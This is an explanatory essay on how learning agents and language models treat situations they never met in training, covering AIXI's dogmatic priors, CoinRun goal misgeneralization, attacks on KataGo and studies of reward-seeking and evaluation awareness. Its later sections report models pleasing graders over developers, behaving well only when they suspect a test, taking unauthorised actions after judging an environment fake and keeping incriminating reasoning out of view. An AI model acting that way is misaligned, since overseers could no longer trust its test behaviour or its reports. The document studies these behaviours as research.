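Suppose a delivery robot can leave a building by the front or the back, but the back door stays locked throughout training. The robot keeps a table with an estimated value for each exit. After each trip, it moves its estimate for the exit it used halfway towards the reward it received. The front exit always pays 5. In one run all the estimates start at 0, and in another they all start at 10:

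| | First run: front | First run: back | Second run: front | Second run: back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| After one trip | 2.5 | 0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| After two trips | 3.75 | 0 | 6.25 | 10 |
| After many trips | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Someone then unlocks the back door, and the robot takes the exit with the higher estimate, which is the front in the first run and the back in the second. The robot had the same experience in both runs, and no number of further trips with the door locked would change either estimate for the back. The two runs differ in the same way as the two office workers, who agreed about everything except what an alarm would mean. Such a disagreement is always possible, according to Pruss's result about Popper functions.

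Leaving the door unlocked during training would help only in the second run. There, one trip by the front lowers the estimate for the front to 7.5, so the robot tries the back and learns its reward. In the first run, a robot that happens to start with the front raises that estimate to 2.5 and never tries the back, even if the reward there is 100. The robot corrects estimates that are too high because it acts on them, but it may never correct one that is too low.

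Tables of probabilities have the same limitation. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a table with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. Each update changed only the entries for the 64 prompts in the current batch. They describe training as multiplying each answer's probability by some factor, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero, just as a hypothesis does under conditionalisation. If no answer in the table has a certain trait, training cannot produce that trait, however highly it would be rewarded.

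### A belief that the agent never tests

A more sophisticated learner can get stuck in the same way. In 2000 Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power. It starts by giving positive probability to every environment a computer program could simulate, which is a form of regularity. It then updates by Bayes' rule and chooses actions to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can still follow a bad policy forever.

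Suppose an agent predicts a sequence of zeros and ones and receives a reward of 1 for each correct prediction. One poor policy gets only every third prediction right. Let ξ be an ordinary mixture of all the environments, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the poor policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, for a small positive ε.

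While the agent follows the policy, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. The agent continues to give ν probability 1/(1 + ε) and ξ probability ε/(1 + ε). If we scale values so that the best possible is 1, departing from the policy is worth at most

0 · 1/(1 + ε) + 1 · ε/(1 + ε) = ε/(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.01, this is just under 0.01. Following the policy is worth about 1/3, so the agent never departs from it, even though guessing at random would be right half the time. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic, and they construct one for every computable policy.

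Lewis worried that an agent would stubbornly disbelieve a hypothesis it had given probability zero. Here the agent gives the truth a probability of about one in a hundred but still never learns it, because none of the agent's actions test it. The agent does learn the true value of its own policy. Its beliefs about everything else resemble a player's off-path beliefs in a game, which can keep the player from making the moves that would refute them.

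Another of Leike and Hutter's priors makes an agent indifferent among all policies. Suppose the agent has two actions at each step and cares only about the first m steps. The prior treats every way of secretly swapping the two actions during those steps as equally likely. Each sequence of actions then has the same chance of producing any given result, so all policies tie. They tie even though every computable environment has positive probability, unlike the worker's plans for the alarm, which tied because the alarm had probability zero.

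One remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward would justify. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. But exploration can lose the agent a lot of reward. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a method that requires the agent to sometimes take actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If ν were the real environment, the agent would lose all its future reward after a single test.

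Exploration is easier to justify if the agent can recover from any mistake. Leike and Hutter note that, in a standard class of environments with this property, a Bayesian agent comes to act optimally, provided it looks further ahead as time goes on.

### Probability that a model leaves unassigned

Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture eventually stop making predictions, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. As a result, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. For example, a model might give one observation probability 0.6 and the only other one 0.3. The missing 0.1 doesn't belong to any event, so this is different from giving an event probability zero.

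If an agent's probabilities for what happens next sum to only 0.9, one interpretation is that the agent has a 0.1 chance of dying. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves that, under the usual definition of value, the agent behaves as if the missing probability led to a state with reward 0 forever. This 0 follows from the definition and does not have to be added to the model. Death is therefore the worst outcome for an agent whose rewards are all positive, but an agent whose rewards are all negative will seek death.

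Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, propose that we can equally well treat the missing probability as ignorance. The agent then considers every probability distribution that fills the gap. A cautious agent values a policy by how well it does under the worst of these distributions.

Their example of a "perilous" environment shows how much the interpretation can matter. At each step the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2. Whenever the agent chooses action 2, the model leaves half of the remaining probability unassigned. The reward at step t has weight 1/2ᵗ, so always choosing action 1 gives a total weighted reward of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1.

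If the agent always chooses action 2, the model assigns probability 1/2ᵗ to the agent receiving the reward at step t. Under the death interpretation, the policy's value is the sum of 2 · 1/2ᵗ · 1/2ᵗ, which is 2/3. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst case assigns a reward of 1 to the missing probability, because this environment gives only rewards of 1 or 2. This adds the sum of 1/2ᵗ · (1 − 1/2ᵗ), which is also 2/3, for a total of 4/3. We could also ignore the missing probability and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

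| Treatment of the missing probability | Always action 1 | Always action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, valued by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Rescaling | 1 | 2 |

The agent should choose action 1 under the death interpretation and action 2 under the other two. Nothing it has observed supports one interpretation over another. But the death and worst-case interpretations agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, because the worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 forever, just as death does.

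Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability usually corresponds to death, and they doubt that ignorance alone justifies assuming the worst. Settling on an interpretation still leaves a familiar gap because, as they note, a policy that is optimal at the start stays optimal as the agent learns, except after histories that had probability zero.

### How neural networks fill the gap

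A neural network computes all its outputs from the same adjustable numbers instead of keeping a separate entry for each situation, so an update for one situation also changes its behaviour in others, including ones that never occurred in training. If the delivery robot used a network, training on the front exit could change its estimate for the back exit. The new estimate might be good, especially if the two exits are similar, but the robot would still have no direct evidence about the back exit.

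The standard example of a wrong guess about situations that never occurred in training comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level, often missing the coin on the way.

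This happened less often when more of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over only the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere, including in the 80 per cent where it had never seen one. The agent generalised as the researchers wanted, but the training rewards were equally consistent with going for the coin only when it lay in the rightmost 20 per cent.

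*CoinRun* (2023) describes ACE, a method that keeps learning in levels where the coin is in new places but receives no information about rewards there. The ACE agent learned to pursue the coin. It could learn from the new levels that the coin was not always at the end, but without rewards it could not learn whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level, so the method's design had to settle that.

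Unfamiliar situations can also expose gaps in skill. The Go program KataGo became stronger than any human mainly by playing against itself, so it had little practice with positions that a strong player would not create. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained opponents to beat it, and these won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They won by tricking KataGo into serious blunders, even though they did not play Go well themselves. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out unaided.

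Wang and colleagues found that training KataGo against the attack did not remove its central weakness. Versions that had practised against known attacks were still vulnerable to related ones, whereas a little variety in training was enough to fix the CoinRun agent's behaviour across the whole level.

### Recent work on reinforcement learning

More varied training may not help if the unwanted policy earns full reward in every situation that training can include. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies a possible case. A language model may do what its developers intend, or it may do whatever it predicts will score well with its grader, the automated process that evaluates its answers. The two policies look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Moving the coin reduces the reward of an agent that always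 runs to the end of the level, but a model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward loses no reward.

To separate the two policies, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained two copies on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other set, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a task in which they had to choose between keeping a promise and finishing the work. The researchers tested two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training:

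| | Broke the promise: grader rewards task completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier stage | 40% | 24% |
| Late stage | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's behaviour came to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. The gap is more informative than the separate percentages because the documents mention honesty so often that they may make a model more honest in general. At the earlier stage, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking.

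Højmark and colleagues point out that, when no grader is present, the approval such a model has been pursuing is "undefined". Like the ratio formula when it yields 0/0, the rule the model followed gives no answer in the new case, although the model will still do something.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Motivations other than pleasing the grader would also do well in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes pleasing the grader as one of a family of motivations that all do as well in training as any motivation could.

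Reward does not determine which of several equally successful motivations a model learns, so other features of training must. One is exploration, because the reward only evaluates motivations that the model explores, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* observes. Another is the model's state before reinforcement learning begins. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates how an early advantage can grow, which it calls "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

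The variety of tasks may matter too. If a training run makes 1,000 updates, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind can gain from about 10 updates, while the habit of working out what the grader wants can gain from all 1,000. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start very unlikely and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. If real training behaves like the toy model, the remedy that worked in CoinRun could make reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning.

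Soubki and colleagues give an exact formula for how training affects traits that the reward does not measure. If training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor ω, and s measures how much of the trait an answer has, the average amount of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and s. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a correct, polite answer or a wrong, rude one, and the reward measures only correctness. If training multiplies the first probability by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, the probability of a polite answer rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

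To test the formula, a small language model was trained on arithmetic questions with four possible answers. Each prompt included a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. When they were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, wrong hints had almost no effect. A hint that is right half the time is more reliable than a random guess, which is right a quarter of the time, so following hints could become more common even though the reward did not depend on them directly. However, the formula describes changes that have already happened and does not predict the effects of later training.

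Good behaviour can also spread to new situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. The new model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 evaluations unlike its training data, and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. When the added conversations were all about health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

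This is encouraging evidence about new subjects and new kinds of task. It is weaker evidence about situations without a grader, because a model disposed to do whatever graders reward might also do well on evaluations. Some situations are also too risky to use as tests. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls a situation a "dangerous input" if an AI could succeed in going rogue there. Developers want good behaviour in these situations, but they can't safely create them to check for it.

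Chance can also have a large effect. In a toy project, *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small language model set its own rewards in 60 training runs. The runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but all ended somewhat differently. One of the resulting models claimed to be the "Guardian Angel of China". The project shows how far small random differences can grow during training, but it is not a case of different policies earning equal reward, because each run set its own rewards.

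### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves that an agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Here, "world model" means the probabilities of each action's results. The term also covers video generators and learned simulators, among other things, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026). Richens and Tom Everitt had already proved in 2024 that an agent that copes with enough kinds of change in its environment must have learned an approximate model of causes and effects.

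The 2025 proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. Suppose we want to know the probability p that pushing a door opens it. We ask the agent to choose between two goals for 100 pushes: having the door open at most k times, or having it open more than k times. A competent agent chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If it switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches 30, p must be about 0.3. We can repeat this for every action and result. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that can observe only part of their environment.

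The theorem applies to an agent's beliefs about situations it has never met only if the agent is already competent at goals involving those situations. If the delivery robot could reliably achieve goals that require the back exit, it would have to know what happens there, but training with the back door locked gives us no reason to think it can achieve them. The dogmatic version of AIXI is not a counterexample to the theorem, because although it predicts the results of its own policy accurately, it would fail at most goals that required a different one.

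A world model can still help with new cases if it represents how things work in general. A robot that has learned about doors, stairs and floors elsewhere in the building may predict correctly what lies behind the locked door. Its experience there is indirect evidence, and it supports the prediction only to the extent that the back of the building resembles the rest.

The method also has trouble telling a probability of zero from a very small one. With 100 pushes, the most revealing question about a rare result is whether it will occur at all. An agent that believes the door never opens will bet that it stays shut, but so will an agent that gives each push a 0.5 per cent chance of opening it, because the chance of 100 failures in a row is about 61 per cent. With longer goals, the method can detect smaller probabilities, but for any fixed length, some positive probabilities are too small for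 this question to distinguish from zero.

The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent can eventually reach any state of its environment from any other. This excludes permanent shutdown and traps such as the one in the dogmatic prior. An agent cannot safely learn about these by trying them, so a good model of them would be especially useful.

Even a perfect world model would not determine the agent's goals. The CoinRun agent could predict exactly what would happen if it touched the coin and still run past it. A model that does what its developers intend and one that acts to please its grader could have the same accurate beliefs about a situation with no grader and still act differently there.

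## Language models that judge their situation unreal or impossible

A language model that meets a situation absent from its training may write that the situation is fake. Recent models have done this with dates later than their training data and with scenarios that look like tests. It is hard to say whether such a model gives the situation probability zero, because it computes probabilities for pieces of text rather than situations.

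### Tokens that a model never produces

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. As *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes the process, a neural network takes the prompt and the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next token. A sampler then draws one, and the process repeats. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) gives the usual formula, called softmax. If the network gives token v the score λ(v), then

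P(v) = exp(λ(v)) / Σ exp(λ(w)),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An exponential is always positive, so every token has some chance, apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

Many systems then remove the unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely ones. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches p. Suppose the text so far is "The alarm is ringing, so I will", and the network gives "leave" 0.70, "wait" 0.25, "finish" 0.04 and everything else 0.01 in total. With k = 2, or with p = 0.9, only "leave" and "wait" remain. The sampler rescales them to about 0.74 and 0.26, and "finish" now has probability zero.

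Someone can still type "finish" into the model's reply and let it continue, which is called prefilling. The network computes the next token after "finish" as it would after any other text. This resembles a Popper function, since the probabilities after "finish" are well defined even though "finish" has probability zero. The main axiom also holds, because the probability of "finish my email" is the probability of "my email" after "finish", multiplied by zero. As with Popper functions, we can't learn from the sampler's ordinary output what it would do after "finish".

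A language model most closely resembles the agent in Siniscalchi's version, which has beliefs only at the points it might reach. The network supplies probabilities given the text so far. It doesn't separately supply probabilities given a condition such as "the reply mentions a fire somewhere". We would have to calculate those with the ratio formula, which gives 0/0 if the sampler can never produce a reply that mentions a fire.

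The comparison is also limited because the model's probabilities are about text. After training on human writing alone, the 0.04 for "finish" is a forecast of what a writer would put next, and people write plenty of sentences they don't believe. After further training as an assistant, it is closer to a policy for choosing words. Neither is a degree of belief about alarms. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes a related point about prompts. A prompt that describes a fire conditions the model on that text existing, and the text could exist because of a fire, a drill or a short story.

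### A model's own words as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can go wrong by learning from text it has just written. Suppose there are two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1.

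In the records, an expert who opens box 1 has the prize in box 1. If the model treats its own choice as evidence of the same kind, it gets

P(prize in 1 given box 1 opened) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 1 + ½ · 0) = 1.

The model is now certain where the prize is because of a choice it made at random. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. Treating the choice as an intervention in Pearl's sense corrects this by cutting the link from the prize's location to the choice, so the probability stays at one half.

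If the frog jumps out, the deluded model faces the main problem of this subject. It gave a frog in box 1 probability zero, so the ratio formula yields 0/0. The model that intervened has no such trouble:

P(prize in 2 given a frog in box 1) = (½ · 1) / (½ · 0 + ½ · 1) = 1.

An agent should therefore learn from the effects of its actions, not from the actions themselves. To do this, it has to know which variables caused the expert's choices. The delusion shrinks when the model can see most of what the expert saw, because its choice then adds little information.

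Ortega and colleagues also showed that the error signal used in training can teach a system to treat data in either way. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) adds that a model can first learn the general structure of a task from records, which takes a lot of data, and then lose the delusion with relatively little further training on what to do given the information it actually has.

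A model needs some way of recognising its own text to treat it differently, and G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that chat models have one. They had five models read their own and each other's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured each model's confidence by how concentrated its next-token probabilities were. Each model was most confident when reading its own answers. There was almost no such difference for a version of Llama 3.1 without chat training or for chat models with about two billion parameters.

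The models could also report tampering. Asked to think of a food, a model selects one before it writes anything. If the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", it could often detect this. They then replaced its stored record of the question with one from a prompt that did ask about haggis. Across five subjects, the probability of a "prefilled" verdict was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the replacement. Afterward it was below 0.01 for four subjects and 0.16 for the fifth. So the model seems to compare the text with what it was going to write. This does not show that it draws the right conclusions about the world from the comparison. G. and Lindsey also did not test long agentic tasks, where a model's own text alternates with documents and tool outputs.

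*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests that inserted text can still strongly affect a model's choice. The researchers stopped models partway through reasoning about a move on a grid, added a sentence saying that, on a second look, the runner-up move was correct, and made them choose at once. The models always switched to the runner-up when they had given their first choice a probability below 0.7, and they switched in 62.5 per cent of cases even when that probability was 0.95 or more. Comparisons with neutral and supportive sentences indicate that the content of the sentence mattered more than the interruption. A real second look would have been a good reason to switch, but the models had not taken one.

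### A year that had not happened yet

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release. Storyboard18 reports that the model kept insisting the year was 2024, the year its training data ended. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the correct year once it could use the internet.

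Users have also seen this doubt in ordinary work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when the model was asked to edit a nonfiction newsletter, the summary of its reasoning described 2025 as the date of a purely fictional scenario. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026) reports that Gemini speculated about a faulty clock or a special testing mode when asked about the year's news. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but took a long time to do so.

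These are anecdotes, but they illustrate the difference between changing a belief and acting on a supposition. Karpathy's model changed its mind when it saw enough evidence, so its disbelief was not a probability of zero that no evidence could change. What the model in jefftk's account wrote about the date was a poor guide to what it would do. It may have kept its doubts and still done the task by working out what to say supposing the date was right.

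### Scenarios that look like tests

The same gap matters more when the task is dangerous. Lynch and co-authors (2025) compared how often models misbehaved when the models said a scenario was real and when they said it was a test. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) cites this work and a study by Needham and colleagues as showing that advanced models often recognise tests and behave well only in them.

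Runs sorted by the model's stated belief may also differ in other ways, because nobody assigned the belief. For example, a model already inclined to refuse may be more likely to write that the request looks like a test. The comparison shows that stated belief and behaviour are correlated, which helps predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that changing the belief would change the behaviour.

Asking a model whether it is being tested can also affect its answer. *I must delete the evidence* gave models instructions to help cover up crimes and added a sentence asking whether this was a test. GPT-5.2 said yes in seven runs out of ten and was unsure in three, and it refused the illegal instructions throughout. But in transcripts, models treated the added question as a sign of a test, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would have thought without it.

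The UK's AI Security Institute avoids some of this by using records of real work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), a model sees two transcripts and is asked which is more likely to come from an evaluation. This measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted. Some suspicion may be unavoidable. If nobody yet gives models control of a certain kind of high-stakes task, a well-informed model should suspect that any such task is a test.

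Concluding that a situation is fake can also make a model behave worse. Suppose an agent could finish its work slightly sooner by wiping some servers, a gain of 1, but wiping them would do damage of 1,000,000 if they are real. If the agent gives a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are real, the expected damage is 1,000 and it should leave them alone. If it gives a chance of zero, the expected damage is zero and wiping them comes out ahead by 1. A ranked list of distributions wouldn't help, because the lower-ranked distributions are used only to break ties, and here there is no tie.

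Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, includes a measure of seriously harmful actions that a model takes after concluding that its situation isn't real. The scores come from about 4,100 automated investigations of each model. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were significantly less likely to cause harm in such cases than the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic also tracks motivated reasoning, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion suits its task, and warns that a model could convince itself that part of its environment is simulated.

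A harmful action in a situation the model seems to judge unreal has two possible explanations, as we would expect from Baccelli's argument about null events. The model may care about real damage but be sure that there is none, or it may care little about damage and be using unreality as an excuse. Effective disbelief, which some designers want for shutdown, would produce the same behavior. If the model says "this is a simulation" before acting, that doesn't settle which explanation is right, because the statement is also behavior with more than one possible explanation.

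Researchers have therefore examined models' internal activity. Anthropic used a tool that describes this activity in English, mainly on transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 that its monitoring had flagged. In some, the model appeared to regard the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action anyway. In others, it appeared to think it was being evaluated but never said so, and it behaved well. Anthropic does not consider these findings signs of significant misalignment, but they show that a model's silence about being tested is weak evidence that it believes its situation is real. Højmark and colleagues report that a similar monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

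Counts of the suspicions a model writes down may not show how many it has. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 voices suspicions of being tested significantly more often than earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts "verbalized metagaming", written reasoning about how the model's work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI also found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and less likely to include incriminating information there. If the count fell in such a model, we couldn't tell whether it had fewer suspicions or wrote fewer of them down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises the same worry about reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

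### Changing the belief

Højmark and colleagues dealt with part of this difficulty in an experiment on OpenAI's o3. They chose a belief about what the model's grader rewarded and trained the model to hold it, so they didn't have to rely on what the model said. Whether the model broke promises came to depend on that belief.

They had two reasons for not just putting the belief in the prompt. The invented facts were often implausible, so a model would probably not believe them if it read them there. One such fact was that OpenAI's leadership had ordered programmers to use one kind of quotation mark. A capable model might also see the prompt as a test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted.

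Instilling a single belief left the model's motive ambiguous. A model that learns the grader likes a certain style might use it to please the grader, or because it infers that users like the style too. So the researchers always taught the model that the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's, such as users who wanted the opposite style, and measured how differently the two copies of the model behaved.

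To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership, and tried to identify which was which. This worked in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four kinds of task. They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained in a setting where cheating on coding tests was rewarded. After that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for one model and from 2 to 15 for the other.

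This is better evidence about preferences than a sorted set of transcripts because it changes the belief while keeping the rest of the model as fixed as possible. But the documents might change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. If a new model shows no gap, it may have no interest in graders, or the documents may not have changed its belief. The finding that the tendency grew during reinforcement learning comes from a single training run.

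Højmark and colleagues suggest using the method to study other dispositions that a model might hide when it recognises a test. Researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that a certain kind of environment is always simulated and another to believe that it is always real, then compare how the copies act there. A difference would show that the belief affects what the model does. Researchers would need a further experiment to learn how the model acts when it is unsure.

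### Newcomb-like questions

Tests of decision theory include direct questions to models about outcomes that a predictor or a copy rules out. Caspar Oesterheld and co-authors published a set of such questions in 2024. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the current version, DTBench, has 130 questions about attitudes and 407 with correct answers. Random guessing scores 40 per cent on the questions with correct answers. One sample question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before playing Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Another, about attitudes, is what an agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against its exact copy.

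The 2024 study found that more capable models were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem, as *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* recounts. The post describes an informal test of seven models in early 2026. All seven took one box. The author then cut the large prize from $1,000,000 to $1,001, and only DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both. The expected winnings, conditional on each choice, are:

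| | Predictor right 99% of the time | Predictor never wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $990.99 | $1,001 |
| Take both | $1,010.01 | $1,000 |

An evidential decision theorist should take both boxes unless the predictor is right more than about 99.95 per cent of the time. DeepSeek did this calculation and switched to taking both boxes. Grok 4 got much the same numbers and still took one box. Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned that taking one box would get it $1,001 instead of $1,000, which is correct only if a wrong prediction has zero probability. Its answer therefore rested on rounding a small probability down to zero, although it had described the predictor only as reliable. Each result comes from a single conversation, and the wording may have affected it.

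Training can change such answers without anyone intending it. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on prisoner's dilemmas against itself. Each copy gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The model produced 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer earned its average score against the other 15. Suppose ten cooperate and six defect. A cooperator averages (9 · 1 − 6 · 1)/15 = 0.2, and a defector averages (10 · 2 + 5 · 0)/15 ≈ 1.33. Training therefore reinforces defection, even though each answer would earn 1 if all 16 cooperated and 0 if all 16 defected.

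In one transcript from halfway through training, the model called the mismatched outcomes impossible, reasoning that identical copies must choose alike. But the copies sampled their answers separately, so mismatches did occur, and they made defection advantageous. A reader suggested in a comment that defecting is probably the right choice here even under theories that usually favour cooperating with a copy.

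The training also changed answers to abstract questions. Afterwards, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. But the model's stated view depended on the wording of the question. When asked whether cooperating with a twin is irrational, the trained model answered yes 18 times out of 20, whereas before training it never did. The trained model never answered yes when asked whether the forum LessWrong, which mostly favours cooperation, recommends irrational behaviour in that game.

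For comparison, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 samples. Under this theory, which is related to updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the output of its own decision procedure that would have the best results. But the models were answering a philosophy question, and the Kimi experiment shows how much such answers can vary with the phrasing. Anthropic instead examines how its models reason in scenarios where the choice of theory could matter, and finds Mythos 5.1 in line with earlier models.

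Even the attitude questions provide little evidence about how an agent treats worlds it has already ruled out. According to a comment quoted in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the dataset has only a few cases like counterfactual mugging, where evidential and updateless theories disagree. A model could side with evidential decision theory on nearly every question, and we still wouldn't know whether it would pay the $100 in counterfactual mugging after the coin landed tails.
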